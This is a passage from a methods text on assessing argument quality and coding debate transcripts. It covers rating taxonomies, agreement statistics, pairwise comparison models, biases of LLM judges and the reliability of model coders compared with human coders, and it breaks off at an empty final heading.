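A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but most everyday arguments only make their conclusions probable. A doctor who diagnoses a common illness from its usual symptoms reasons well, even if the patient turns out to have a rare one. Researchers therefore can't use the accuracy of verdicts as a substitute for measuring the quality of the arguments behind them.

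### Fifteen dimensions of quality

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi et al., 2017) surveys theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and combines their criteria into 15 dimensions: an overall score, three main dimensions, and 11 subdimensions of those three.

| Main dimension | Part | An argument does well if |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logical) | Local acceptability | its premises are reasonable to believe |
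| | Local relevance | its premises count for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | its premises together give enough support for the conclusion |
| Effectiveness (rhetorical) | Credibility | it makes the author seem worth believing |
| | Emotional appeal | it stirs feelings that make the audience more receptive |
| | Clarity | its language is correct, unambiguous and no more complex than necessary |
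| | Appropriateness | its language suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| | Arrangement | it presents the issue, reasons and conclusion in the right order |
| Reasonableness (dialectical) | Global acceptability | the audience accepts its reasons as worth considering and the way it presents them |
| | Global relevance | it helps people reach a conclusion on the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | it answers the objections one could expect |

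Cogency replaces soundness because the truth of a premise is often unclear. It requires premises to be reasonable to believe rather than true. None of the 15 dimensions covers whether the conclusion is true, so a researcher has to record that separately.

Wachsmuth and colleagues give the example of an argument against the death penalty: everyone has an inalienable right to life, even a murderer, and execution violates it. The argument is clear and its conclusion follows. But some readers may reject the premise, and others may accept it and still think another consideration matters more.

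An argument is effective if it persuades its target audience. A rater who scores effectiveness is predicting how that audience will react, and may be wrong. Only a persuasion study can show whether the argument changes minds.

Raters' scores on the three main dimensions are strongly correlated. In the data that Wachsmuth and colleagues collected, cogency and effectiveness have a correlation of 0.81, and all three dimensions correlate with overall quality at 0.81 or more. One possible explanation is that cogent arguments are more persuasive. Another is that, because the same people scored every dimension of each text, someone who liked an argument may have given it higher scores on all of them. Having a different group of raters score each dimension would help to separate the two explanations.

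### How closely experts agree

Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts score 320 posts from online debate sites on a scale from 1 to 3. All three experts regarded 304 of the posts as arguments. The researchers measured agreement on these 304 with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

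These modest figures describe only the two experts who agreed most on each dimension. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, recalculated alpha for all three experts and found 0.37 for cogency, 0.31 for effectiveness and 0.44 for both reasonableness and overall quality. In an earlier pilot, seven of the researchers who devised the taxonomy scored 20 comments, and alpha was at most 0.22 on every dimension. They then discussed their differences and rewrote the guidelines.

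When the three experts each gave a post a different score, Wachsmuth and colleagues recorded a 2. For example, a post arguing for a ban on plastic water bottles received effectiveness scores of 3, 1 and 2. A 2 in the final data can therefore mean that the raters found an argument middling or that they disagreed completely. Wachsmuth and colleagues report that at least two of the three experts agreed on 87.5% to 98% of posts, depending on the dimension, but three people picking scores at random would produce such a majority 78% of the time.

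The 98% agreement was for global sufficiency, which had an alpha of only 0.27. Few posts answered any objections, so 231 of the 304 received the lowest score. With so little variation, raters could agree on most posts without being able to tell good rebuttals from bad ones. The only post to receive the top score opposed the ban and answered the objection about plastic waste by pointing to compostable bottles. Debate transcripts contain far more rebuttals and would test this dimension better.

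### Rating scales and comparisons

Low agreement between raters may come partly from the rating scale. Suppose a strict rater gives argument A a 2 and argument B a 1, while a lenient rater gives them a 3 and a 2. Both prefer A, but they score each argument differently. If the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, both arguments get a 2 and appear equally good.

Raters who score arguments on a numeric scale may have different ideas of what a 2 means. Asking them which of two arguments is better avoids this problem. *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) adds that researchers often average ratings as if the steps on the scale were equal, although raters may see a larger gap between 1 and 2 than between 2 and 3.

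Comparisons show which arguments in a set are better, but not whether any of them is good, because even a set of poor arguments has a best one. A study that has to judge whether arguments meet some standard needs to either use a rating scale or include a few reference arguments of known quality in every set.

Comparing every possible pair is also expensive, since 64 arguments form 2,016 pairs. Gienapp and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons by dividing the arguments on each topic into eight groups arranged in a ring. Online workers compared each argument only with those in its own group and the two neighbouring groups, which took about a third of the possible comparisons. This still cost about $269 per dimension, while they estimate that having five people rate every argument on a scale would cost roughly $150.

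The Webis-ArgQuality-20 dataset contains 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. Workers compared nearly 14,000 pairs on each of the three main dimensions, without seeing the taxonomy's definitions. For logical quality they chose the text with the better logical structure, for rhetorical quality the one with the better "style of speech", and for dialectical quality the one that would be more useful in a debate. These questions are easier to answer, but they measure something slightly different from what the taxonomy defines, since a text with worse style may still persuade its audience better.

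Before collecting the data, Gienapp and colleagues tested how few comparisons would be enough. They used an older dataset with 32 arguments per topic and five judgments of every pair, 2,480 judgments in all. A ranking based on 368 of these, each of a different pair, had a correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. With two judgments each of half as many pairs, the correlation was 0.91. They therefore had only one worker judge each pair in the new dataset. The test shows that researchers can use fewer comparisons. Neither the test nor the new dataset, which has only one worker per pair, can show that people agree more when comparing arguments than when rating them.

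### Turning comparisons into scores

To turn the results of comparisons into scores, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a positive number called its strength. The probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose raters prefer argument A to argument B in 30 of 40 comparisons, and prefer B to argument C twice as often as they prefer C to B. A is then three times as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C. If C has a strength of 1, B has 2 and A has 6. The model predicts that A will beat C with probability 6 / (6 + 1), or about 86%, even if nobody has compared the two. With a larger set of arguments, software finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

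With only forty comparisons, the true rate at which A beats B could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 86%. Even if the two-to-one ratio between B and C is exact, the predicted rate at which A beats C ranges from 75% to 92%.

The model assumes that an argument has the same strength against every opponent, which can be false in a debate. Suppose C is a short reply that exposes a mistake in A. C is a weak case on its own and loses to B, but raters who see it beside A notice the mistake and prefer C. If A wins only 16 of 40 comparisons with C instead of the predicted 34, no set of strengths can fit all three results. The software will still produce scores, so the researcher should leave some comparisons out of the fitting, predict their results, and check the predictions against the raters' choices. Gienapp and colleagues point out that earlier work assumed without evidence that arguments can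 be put in a single order of convincingness.

The calculation can also fail. If no comparison links two groups of arguments, their strengths can't be put on the same scale. An argument that has won every comparison gets an infinite strength, because a larger number always fits the data better. Gienapp and colleagues solve both problems by adding an imaginary argument that has won once and lost once against every real one. They also extend the formula to allow for ties, which made up 14% to 18% of the workers' answers.

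### Model judges of argument pairs

In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open models judge 13,952 argument pairs from Webis-ArgQuality-20 on all three dimensions. The models answered A, B or Tie. Some prompts contained only the question, some added three worked examples from the same topic, and some listed the parts of the dimension as criteria.

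Llama-70B with worked examples did best. Its agreement with the workers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.493, which the paper describes as moderate. Kappa is meant to correct for chance, so a judge who ignores the arguments should score about zero. But in the paper's results, random labels score about 0.29 and always answering A scores between 0.41 and 0.44, so 0.493 is much less impressive than it looks. Calculating kappa in the ordinary way, from the raw agreement and the share of each label, gives only about 0.2.

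Llama-70B's raw agreement with the workers was 52.9%, compared with 46% to 48% for always answering A. It almost never chose Tie, so it got most of the ties wrong. It did better at ranking whole sets of arguments. The strengths calculated from its answers correlated at 0.47 with those calculated from the workers' answers, compared with 0.10 for always answering A. Its answers clearly reflected some differences in quality, or at least in what workers liked.

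Ocampo and colleagues ran each model three times and describe the labels as stable, reporting differences in at most 7.75% of cases. But this figure counts only the pairs that received all three possible labels. It comes from the least stable configuration, Mistral-22B with worked examples, in which another 57% of pairs received two different labels and only 35% received the same label in every run.

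Most of the small models gave identical labels in all three runs. This is surprising at temperature 1, where a model that gives two labels similar probabilities should sometimes output each. The runs may have used the same random numbers, in which case repeating them would not test stability.

A stable judge can still be inaccurate. Mistral-7B without examples never changed a label, but it agreed with the workers on 27% of pairs, below the 36% for random labels. It answered Tie on more than half of the pairs.

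The workers' answers are an uncertain benchmark too, because only one person judged each pair. Suppose a typical worker picks the majority answer on 75% of pairs. A judge who always picked the majority answer would then agree with the workers on 75% of pairs, so no model could be expected to do much better. If workers were more consistent, the limit would be higher and 52.9% would look worse. A researcher could estimate the limit by having several more workers judge a random sample of a few hundred pairs.

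Llama-70B's raw agreement was almost identical on all three dimensions, at about 53%. Ocampo and colleagues take this to mean that the dimensions were equally difficult. It could also mean that the model formed one general impression and used it for all three. A direct test is to break the logic of a well-written argument without changing its style, for example by replacing a relevant premise with an irrelevant one. If the model judges the dimensions separately, the logical score should fall much more than the clarity score.

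### Model judges of whole speeches

A benchmark with many raters per text allows a better test. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches, averaging 614 words. Expert human debaters had given 152 of them, and the rest came from older software or were assembled from arguments written by people. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side, and 23 models answered the same question.

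To compare models with individual people, Sternlicht and colleagues took pairs of raters who had scored at least 50 of the same speeches and replaced one member of each pair with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining rater as closely as another person did, and Qwen-72B agreed more closely. Individual raters often disagree, so this doesn't make Qwen-72B better than a panel of people. The researchers therefore also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the average of the 15 human ratings. Larger models generally did better on this test, though the reasoning model o3 did comparatively poorly.

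The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but ranked the speeches less accurately. Kappa depends on how often a judge uses each score, but ranking accuracy doesn't. A judge that puts every speech in the right order but scores each one a point too low would have a perfect ranking and a poor kappa.

Strong models gave lower scores than people did, but not evenly. Like people, Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches an average of about 4, but it gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. The gap between the two groups of speeches was therefore 2.5 points in Qwen-72B's scores, compared with only about half a point in people's. A researcher who used the model to compare two debating systems would probably pick the right winner but could greatly exaggerate the difference.

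Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five of their selected model judges rated these higher than the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so the result shows only how model judges rate them. The judges may have given GPT-4.1 higher ratings because it wrote neat paragraphs with an introduction and a summary, while the human speeches were transcripts of recordings. Hackenburg and colleagues measured human opinions and found that AI systems persuaded people better than elite debaters did, so their experiments are stronger evidence of how well models argue.

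### Checking for length, position and own-output bias

Longer arguments tend to get higher scores, even from people. In Webis-ArgQuality-20, quality correlates with word count at 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the dimension of quality. Among texts of more than 100 words, the correlation falls to between 0.28 and 0.37. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that much of the overall pattern comes from very short texts that deserve their low scores.

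Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, trained a simple program to predict the average scores of the three experts in the 2017 study. When the program used only measures of length, such as the number of words and sentences, its predictions of the overall score were off by an average of 0.36 points on the three-point scale, compared with 0.45 for always predicting the average score. Adding its other information about the text, including vocabulary and spelling, did not reduce the error, which was 0.37. A model judge can therefore match expert scores to some extent without following the arguments.

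A researcher can check whether a judge rewards length itself by padding arguments with sentences that repeat existing points and having the judge compare each padded version with its original. If the judge prefers the longer version in 70 of 100 pairs, with each version shown first equally often, it is biased towards length. Word limits prevent some of this bias, and Sternlicht and colleagues cut GPT-4.1's speeches to 600 words. Removing every effect of length statistically may go too far, however, because an argument that gives evidence and answers objections needs more words than a bare claim.

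Some of the models that Ocampo and colleagues tested had extreme position bias. Without worked examples, Mistral-22B chose the second argument in about 90% of pairs, while the workers chose it in about 41%. Command-R-104B chose the first argument in 72% to 80% of pairs. A majority vote over several runs doesn't correct this bias if the arguments appear in the same order each time.

Showing each pair in both orders, as researchers do with whole debates, reveals a judge's bias toward the argument in a particular position. Suppose a judge picks the better argument in 40 of 100 pairs regardless of order, and picks whichever argument comes first in the other 60. If each pair is shown once, and the better argument comes first in half of those 60, the judge is right on 70 pairs, which seems reasonably good. When each pair is shown in both orders, the same argument wins twice in only 40 pairs. The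 researcher can count the other 60 as ties and report that number.

A model acting as judge may also prefer its own writing. Suppose models X and Y each write speeches and each judge all of them. X rates its own speeches 0.5 points higher than Y's, while Y rates its own 0.1 points higher than X's. If both favour themselves equally, each adds 0.3 points to its own speeches, and X's are 0.2 points better. That assumption may be false, so it is safer to use judges from other companies as well. When Sternlicht and colleagues did this, Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B also preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to the human ones, so GPT-4.1's preference for its own output can't fully explain the result. Models from different companies may still favour the same polished style, and only human ratings of a sample of the speeches could rule that out.

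### Whose judgment counts

Most studies combine ratings into an average or a majority vote and treat disagreement as error. Romberg and colleagues argue that this discards information. People with different values and experiences may have good reasons to judge an argument differently, and a majority vote can remove a minority's view. If five raters give an argument 1 and five give it 5, the average is 3, the same as if all ten had given it 3. Romberg and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every individual rating, an approach they call *perspectivist*.

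Their reanalysis shows that the results depend heavily on who rates the posts. Students and online workers, as well as the three experts, had scored the posts from the 2017 study. Alpha was about 0.2 among the students and 0.1 among the online workers. Even a model that perfectly predicted the experts' average scores for overall quality would miss the students' averages by 0.69 points on the three-point scale.

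Bradley-Terry scores can also hide differences between groups of raters. Suppose a third of raters rank three arguments A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model gives all three arguments the same strength, as if nobody had a preference. Separate scores for each group would reveal these differences, if the researcher knows which raters belong to each group.

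A study that keeps every rating must still decide whose ratings to collect. Some disagreement is error, as Romberg and colleagues acknowledge, and some comes from ambiguous texts. Having the same people rate some arguments again a few weeks later helps to distinguish both from differences in standards. Someone who gives a 2 and then a 4 is probably unsure or inattentive, while two groups that keep giving different scores probably have different standards. But a stable difference may still come from a mistake shared within a group, especially in judgments of logic. If a group accepts an inference that doesn't follow, its ratings help predict what will persuade that group, but they don't make the argument cogent.

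Because effectiveness is defined relative to a target audience, a study has to say which audience it is about and recruit raters who represent it. For a study of political persuasion, the audience might be a country's voters. For a judged debate, it is the people or models who will give the verdicts. Of the 103 datasets that Romberg and colleagues reviewed, only five had chosen raters to balance characteristics such as politics or gender, and only 24 had published individual ratings. For most of the datasets without published individual ratings, nobody can check whether a middling average came from agreement or from two groups with opposite views.

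## Coding what happens in debate transcripts

Researchers use *content coding* to count things debaters do, such as conceding a point or leaving an objection unanswered, which ratings of quality don't show. Coders follow written rules, called a *codebook*, to assign each part of a transcript to a category.

### From transcript to codes

Suppose the physics researcher wants to know whether debaters concede more often in debates that end with a correct verdict. She first chooses the unit that coders will label. A three-round debate has six turns and perhaps 48 sentences. If three sentences are concessions and two of them are in the same turn, concessions make up 6% of sentences but appear in 33% of turns. Coding whole debates would record only that this one contained a concession. Turns are often a good compromise, but a long turn has more room for a concession, so conditions with longer turns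 will seem to have more concessions.

Next, she writes the codebook. She might define a concession as accepting a point that weakens one's own answer, and add examples from the side arguing that the glass overflows. "It's true that floating ice already displaces water" counts, but "I see what you mean, but that's wrong" doesn't, because the speaker accepts nothing. She decides not to count a borderline case, "Even if the ice displaces water, melting adds more," because the speaker grants the point only for the sake of argument.

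The coders practise on transcripts from outside the study and discuss their differences. If they settled the rules on the turns later used to measure agreement, their agreement would look better than it is. The researcher should also finalise the codebook before the main coding starts, because changing a rule halfway through means recoding everything already coded.

Coders who know the condition or the outcome may see what they expect to see. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) shows how to prevent this with a short coding guide. In that study, models audited computer code using notes, some of them deliberately false. Coders saw the notes and the model's answer, but not the condition or whether the verdict was right. They recorded whether the model checked a note against the code, whether it rejected a false note, and whether its verdict relied on a note, answering yes, no, or a question mark if unsure.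 In debate studies, the transcript can reveal the condition, because a consultant has no opponent to answer. Researchers can still hide the verdicts and the models' names, and shuffle the transcripts from all conditions together.

Two people then independently code a random sample of the turns. The researcher calculates their agreement before they discuss their coding, because afterwards they will agree on almost everything. The two coders then settle their disagreements by discussion or by asking a third coder.

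It is also worth examining why coders disagree, because the remedy depends on the cause. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five causes: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the coder. A coder who makes errors because of tiredness needs a break, an ambiguous rule needs rewriting, and coders need to see the earlier turns if a single turn can't show whether the speaker has changed position.

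### Agreement beyond chance

*Cohen's kappa* corrects the agreement between two coders for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 200 turns, and each marks 10% of them as concessions.

| | Coder B: concession | Coder B: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: concession | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Coder A: none | 8 | 172 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

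The two coders agree on 184 turns, or 92%. But if each had labeled 20 turns as concessions at random, they would still agree on about 82%, because both would choose "concession" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and "none" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, just below the 0.6 that researchers conventionally require for "substantial" agreement. In the table, both coders saw a concession in only 12 of the 28 turns where at least one did.

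If each coder had marked half of the turns, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. Coders may therefore disagree equally often on a rare code with a low kappa and a common code with a high one, so it helps to publish the counts as well.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the coders disagree on 8% of turns and would disagree on about 18% by chance, so alpha is also about 0.56. Alpha's advantage is that it works with more than two coders and with missing codes. On rating scales, it can also give more weight to a disagreement between 1 and 4 than to one between 1 and 2.

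Neither statistic shows that the codes are correct. If both coders count every "good point, but" as a concession, they can reach a kappa of 1 while measuring politeness. Harvey and colleagues therefore separate reliability (whether a measurement can be repeated) from validity (whether it captures the intended concept).

### A coding scheme applied to model debates

Researchers can sometimes reuse an existing codebook. The Conversational Argument Coding Scheme, which Canary and Seibold developed for arguments between people, labels the function of each statement. Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, applied it to debates between models and found that ten of its codes appeared.

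| Group | Code | What the speaker does |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Assertion | States a belief or opinion |
| | Proposition | Calls for discussion or action |
| Developing points | Elaboration | Supports a statement with evidence or clarification |
| | Amplification | Draws an explicit inference |
| | Justification | Appeals to a norm, value or rule of logic |
| Convergence | Agreement | Agrees |
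| | Acknowledgement | Recognises a point without agreeing |
| Prompters | Objection | Denies that a statement is true |
| | Challenge | Raises a problem that must be settled before agreement |
| | Response | Supports a statement that someone has refuted |

The scheme has no separate code for concessions. They would fall under Agreement, together with cases where the speaker agrees without giving up a position, so the physics researcher would have to add a code for them.

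Khatri and colleagues had five copies of Qwen 2.5 72B grade school essays on a scale from 1 to 6. Four of them proposed a score, gave grounds, linked the grounds to the grading criteria and offered a rebuttal, and the fifth decided the score. Two coders practised on pilot turns, coded all turns independently and settled their differences by discussion. A turn could receive several codes. Khatri and colleagues publish the agreed codes but don't report how closely the coders agreed before discussion.

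The final score matched the experts' score for 20 of the 72 essays. The researchers compared these debates with the other 52 using epistemic network analysis, which records which codes occur together in a debate. In the accurate debates, Justification tended to occur with Agreement and Elaboration. In the inaccurate ones, models proposed, challenged and defended scores without tying them to the grading criteria. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to require references to the criteria and graded the same essays again. Turns coded as Justification rose from 52 to 225 out of 360, Objections fell from 57 to 12, and the number of scores matching the experts' rose from 20 to 29.

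It's less clear that better justification caused the improvement. The new prompts required references to the criteria, so the rise in Justification mainly shows that the models followed instructions. With these prompts, the accurate and inaccurate debates looked the same in the network analysis, and Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may simply have made every debate sound well grounded. The improvement itself is also uncertain. Seventeen scores became correct and eight became wrong, and if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this favourable would occur about 5% of the time.

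The contrast between accurate and inaccurate debates in the first round may also be exaggerated. The analysis picks the combination of codes that best separates the two groups, then tests how far apart the groups are on that combination. With many possible combinations and only 72 debates, some separation would appear even if the labels "accurate" and "inaccurate" were assigned at random. Shuffling the labels many times and repeating the whole analysis each time would show how much separation to expect by chance.

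### The Discourse Quality Index

Steenbergen and colleagues published the *Discourse Quality Index* in 2003 to measure how well politicians deliberate in parliament. Coders score each speech that contains a policy proposal on seven categories: participation, the level of justification, the content of justification, respect for the groups a policy would help, respect for others' demands, respect for counterarguments, and constructive politics.

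Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, built a computational version of the DQI and tested it on 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. They split each transcript into segments of up to 1,500 words and had six models score every segment on every category. They converted scores on different scales to a common range of 1 to 4, so that a 1 on a scale from 0 to 2 became 2.5. They then averaged each category across a meeting's segments and averaged the categories into one overall score, which the original index has no standard way of producing. With this averaging, a courteous meeting in which nobody gives reasons can score as high as a rude one full of good reasons.

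The team also had models write new codebooks from academic literature, from ten transcripts, or from both. To check validity, they had another model, GPT-6-luna, rate short exchanges as good or bad deliberation. It matched human ratings on 82% of a 50-exchange test set, which excluded exchanges that divided the human raters.

| Codebook | Agreement between the six models (alpha) | Correlation with GPT-6-luna's ratings |
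|---|---|---|
| Original index, adapted | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Written from literature | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Written from literature and transcripts | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Written from transcripts (three versions) | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.59 to 0.62 |

The models agreed most when they used the codebooks written from transcripts, but their results with those codebooks were not the closest to the ratings. Agreement also varied widely between categories. Alpha was 0.83 for procedural decorum in one codebook, but 0.08 for the level of justification in the original index. The codebooks written from transcripts have no category for justification, which probably explains part of their higher agreement. Researchers can raise average agreement by dropping categories that are hard to judge, but a hard category such as justification may be the one that matters most in a study of argument.

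### Good manners without joint reasoning

Flechtner (2026, *The Deliberative Deficit*) argues that schemes like the Discourse Quality Index measure how models talk but not whether they reason together. He had groups of five models discuss 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy and healthcare. He ran each topic five times with each of 11 model configurations under each of three prompting conditions, for a total of 1,980 runs. A third of the runs had no discussion and served as a baseline. The discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 on an automated version of the index, compared with 2.98 for people in a European deliberation experiment.

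Flechtner measured joint reasoning with the *Deliberative Reason Index*. Before and after the discussion, each participant rates a list of considerations about the topic and ranks the possible policies. For each pair of participants, the researcher calculates the correlation between their ratings and the correlation between their rankings. If the pair share an understanding of how the considerations bear on the policies, the two correlations should be similar, even if they disagree about what to do. The index is one minus twice the average gap between the correlations. If a pair's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the index for that pair is 0.2.

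In the human assemblies, the index rose by 0.099 on average. Models given detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained 0.029 over the baseline, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. They gained most on a concrete question about a bridge, and their scores fell on contested questions such as a city's policy on begging.

Five models that gave identical answers would also score a perfect 1 on the index without any reasoning, because both correlations would be 1 for every pair. Flechtner therefore measured how much participants' answers differed, and found that model groups started with about a third of the diversity of human groups. In a test of only 60 discussions, he gave the models personas based on real participants. Their answers became more diverse than people's, but the index still didn't rise.

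A high score for respect and justification is weak evidence that an exchange accomplished anything. In judged debates, researchers can compare the codes with the accuracy of the verdicts. In group debates on moral or political questions, they need another outcome measure, and the Deliberative Reason Index is one candidate.

### How many different arguments there are

Coding can also capture what debaters say. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied how varied people's and models' arguments are. They collected 1,039 short essays by invited writers on 195 questions from a *New York Times* debate series, and had five models from different companies answer the same questions. Gemini 3 Flash then extracted each essay's main argument and judged how much each pair of arguments on the same question overlapped. An argument counted as unique if it did not substantially overlap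 with any other in a sample of up to five from the same group.

Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% among the models. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models wrote that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this, and others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures. In essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of supporting arguments were unique among people and 9.1% among models.

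Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments to check the coding. Their kappa was 0.61 with four degrees of overlap and 0.80 with two, and on the two-level scale Gemini agreed with each of them on 93% of pairs. Each argument takes part in up to four comparisons, so if Gemini wrongly marked 7% of pairs as overlapping, it would count about a quarter of unique arguments as repeated. Such errors can't plausibly explain the whole difference between models and people. If models' arguments were as varied as people's, Gemini would have to have wrongly marked about half of the models' pairs as overlapping and none of the human pairs.

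The 3.4% also exaggerates how alike the models are because it describes one representative argument per model, chosen from several essays, and leaves out the rarer arguments a model sometimes makes. When Kim and colleagues asked each model for a varied set of essays, between 45% and 82% of its arguments were unique, but a typical model still missed about half of the arguments that people had made. These results come from essays rather than debates, but if models are as similar in a group debate, reading each other's arguments will give them little they would not have thought of alone.

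### How model coders produce false conclusions

Kim and colleagues had too many arguments to compare by hand, so they needed a *model coder*, a language model that applies a codebook in place of a person. Model coders are cheap and don't get tired, but they make mistakes, and even rare mistakes can distort a comparison.

A model coder can label most turns correctly and still create a false difference between conditions. Suppose debaters and consultants both concede a point in 20% of their turns, and a model codes 1,000 turns from each condition. Its only errors are in the debates, where it mistakes 100 polite acknowledgements for concessions. It codes 95% of all turns correctly, but it finds concessions in 30% of debate turns and 20% of consultancy turns. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns of this problem and also uses the figure of 95%. *Benchmark Illusion*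 (2026) explains that estimates are unbiased only if the coder's errors average out to zero within every group being compared. Models make different errors, so the choice of model coder can change a study's result.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a study's conclusions change when models label the texts instead of people. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science that already had human labels, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing statements on the economy than Labour ones.

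| Source of labels | Found an effect where human labels showed none | Missed an effect | Reversed an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the three error rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. Even the best model led to a wrong conclusion in almost a third of cases. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold of statistical significance. More accurate labelling lowered the risk, but not reliably. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on a measure of labelling accuracy (weighted F1) and still led to wrong conclusions half of the time. The risk was no lower for tasks on which people agreed closely.

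A dishonest researcher could get false results much more often by trying several models and prompts and reporting only one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68.3% of those with an effect, at least one combination reversed its direction. Restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses without an effect.

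These rates depend on the tests as well as the models. Baumann and colleagues treat the result from human labels as the truth, but it is also an estimate. Near the threshold, a second group of human coders would sometimes reach a different conclusion. They also built about half of the hypotheses automatically, by comparing texts that contain a certain word with texts that don't. All 18 models are well behind today's best. Larger models made fewer errors, so current ones may do better, but the gains were shrinking. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama models only from 37% to 32%.

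### When model coders did well

Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*. They recoded messages between participants in three published experiments. They had three models code each message or conversation five times and took the most common answer. Three research assistants coded the same material with the same instructions.

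The researchers required that the models differ from the new human coders, who were research assistants, no more than the assistants differed from the original coders, and that the published conclusions still hold. The models met both standards. Their average kappa with the assistants was 0.750, while the assistants' kappa with the original coding was 0.682. In one of the experiments, a promise from one player had made a good outcome for both players more likely, and this result held with either set of codes.

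The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Baranski and colleagues tested whether the main findings of three papers still held, and the promise effect was far from the significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues tested thousands of hypotheses, many of them close to the threshold, and used one model and one prompt at a time. The standard of 0.682 was also fairly easy to exceed, because the original papers had used different coding methods, which would lower their agreement with the new human codes.

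Even so, the models coded some categories poorly. Groups of participants had invented shorthand that research assistants understood but the models misinterpreted. Explaining these terms in the prompt raised agreement for the worst category to a substantial level and let the models reproduce all the published results. Baranski and colleagues therefore recommend that people always code part of the data to find the models' errors. Because researchers then adjust the prompt until the models' codes match the human ones, they should make the final comparison on data they didn't use for the adjustment.

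Repeating the coding with the same model hardly changed the results, and adding other models helped only modestly, probably because models share biases. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two model coders discuss the cases they disagreed on. The coders were more accurate with shorter codebooks and, more surprisingly, when their disagreements were intense and remained unresolved, so quick agreement between model coders is not a sign that they are right.

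### Correcting an estimate with human codes

If people code a random sample of the turns, a researcher can measure the model coder's error and subtract it. Suppose the model marks 30% of a study's 5,000 turns as concessions. People then code 200 of the 5,000 turns, chosen at random. The model had marked 31% of these 200 as concessions, but people mark 24%, so the model overcounts by 7 percentage points. The corrected estimate for the whole study is 30 − 7, or 23%.

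The researcher could also ignore the model and report the human figure of 24%. The corrected estimate is usually more precise because it also uses the other 4,800 turns. If people and the model disagreed on 22 of the 200 turns, its margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the human codes alone. This advantage shrinks as they disagree more, and with enough disagreement the corrected estimate is less precise than the human one.

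The 200 turns have to be a random sample. If people coded only the turns that were difficult for the model, its error on those turns would be a poor estimate of its error on the others, unless the researcher knew each turn's chance of selection and adjusted for it. A comparison between debate and consultancy needs a random sample from each condition, because the model may overcount concessions in one and not in the other.

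Baumann and colleagues tested design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, two methods that extend this idea to more complex analyses. Without correction, mixing human and model labels gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases where there was no effect. The corrections reduced this rate sharply, and confidence-driven inference brought it down to the intended 5%. However, they also increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could lower the risk.

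### Testing whether a model can replace a human coder

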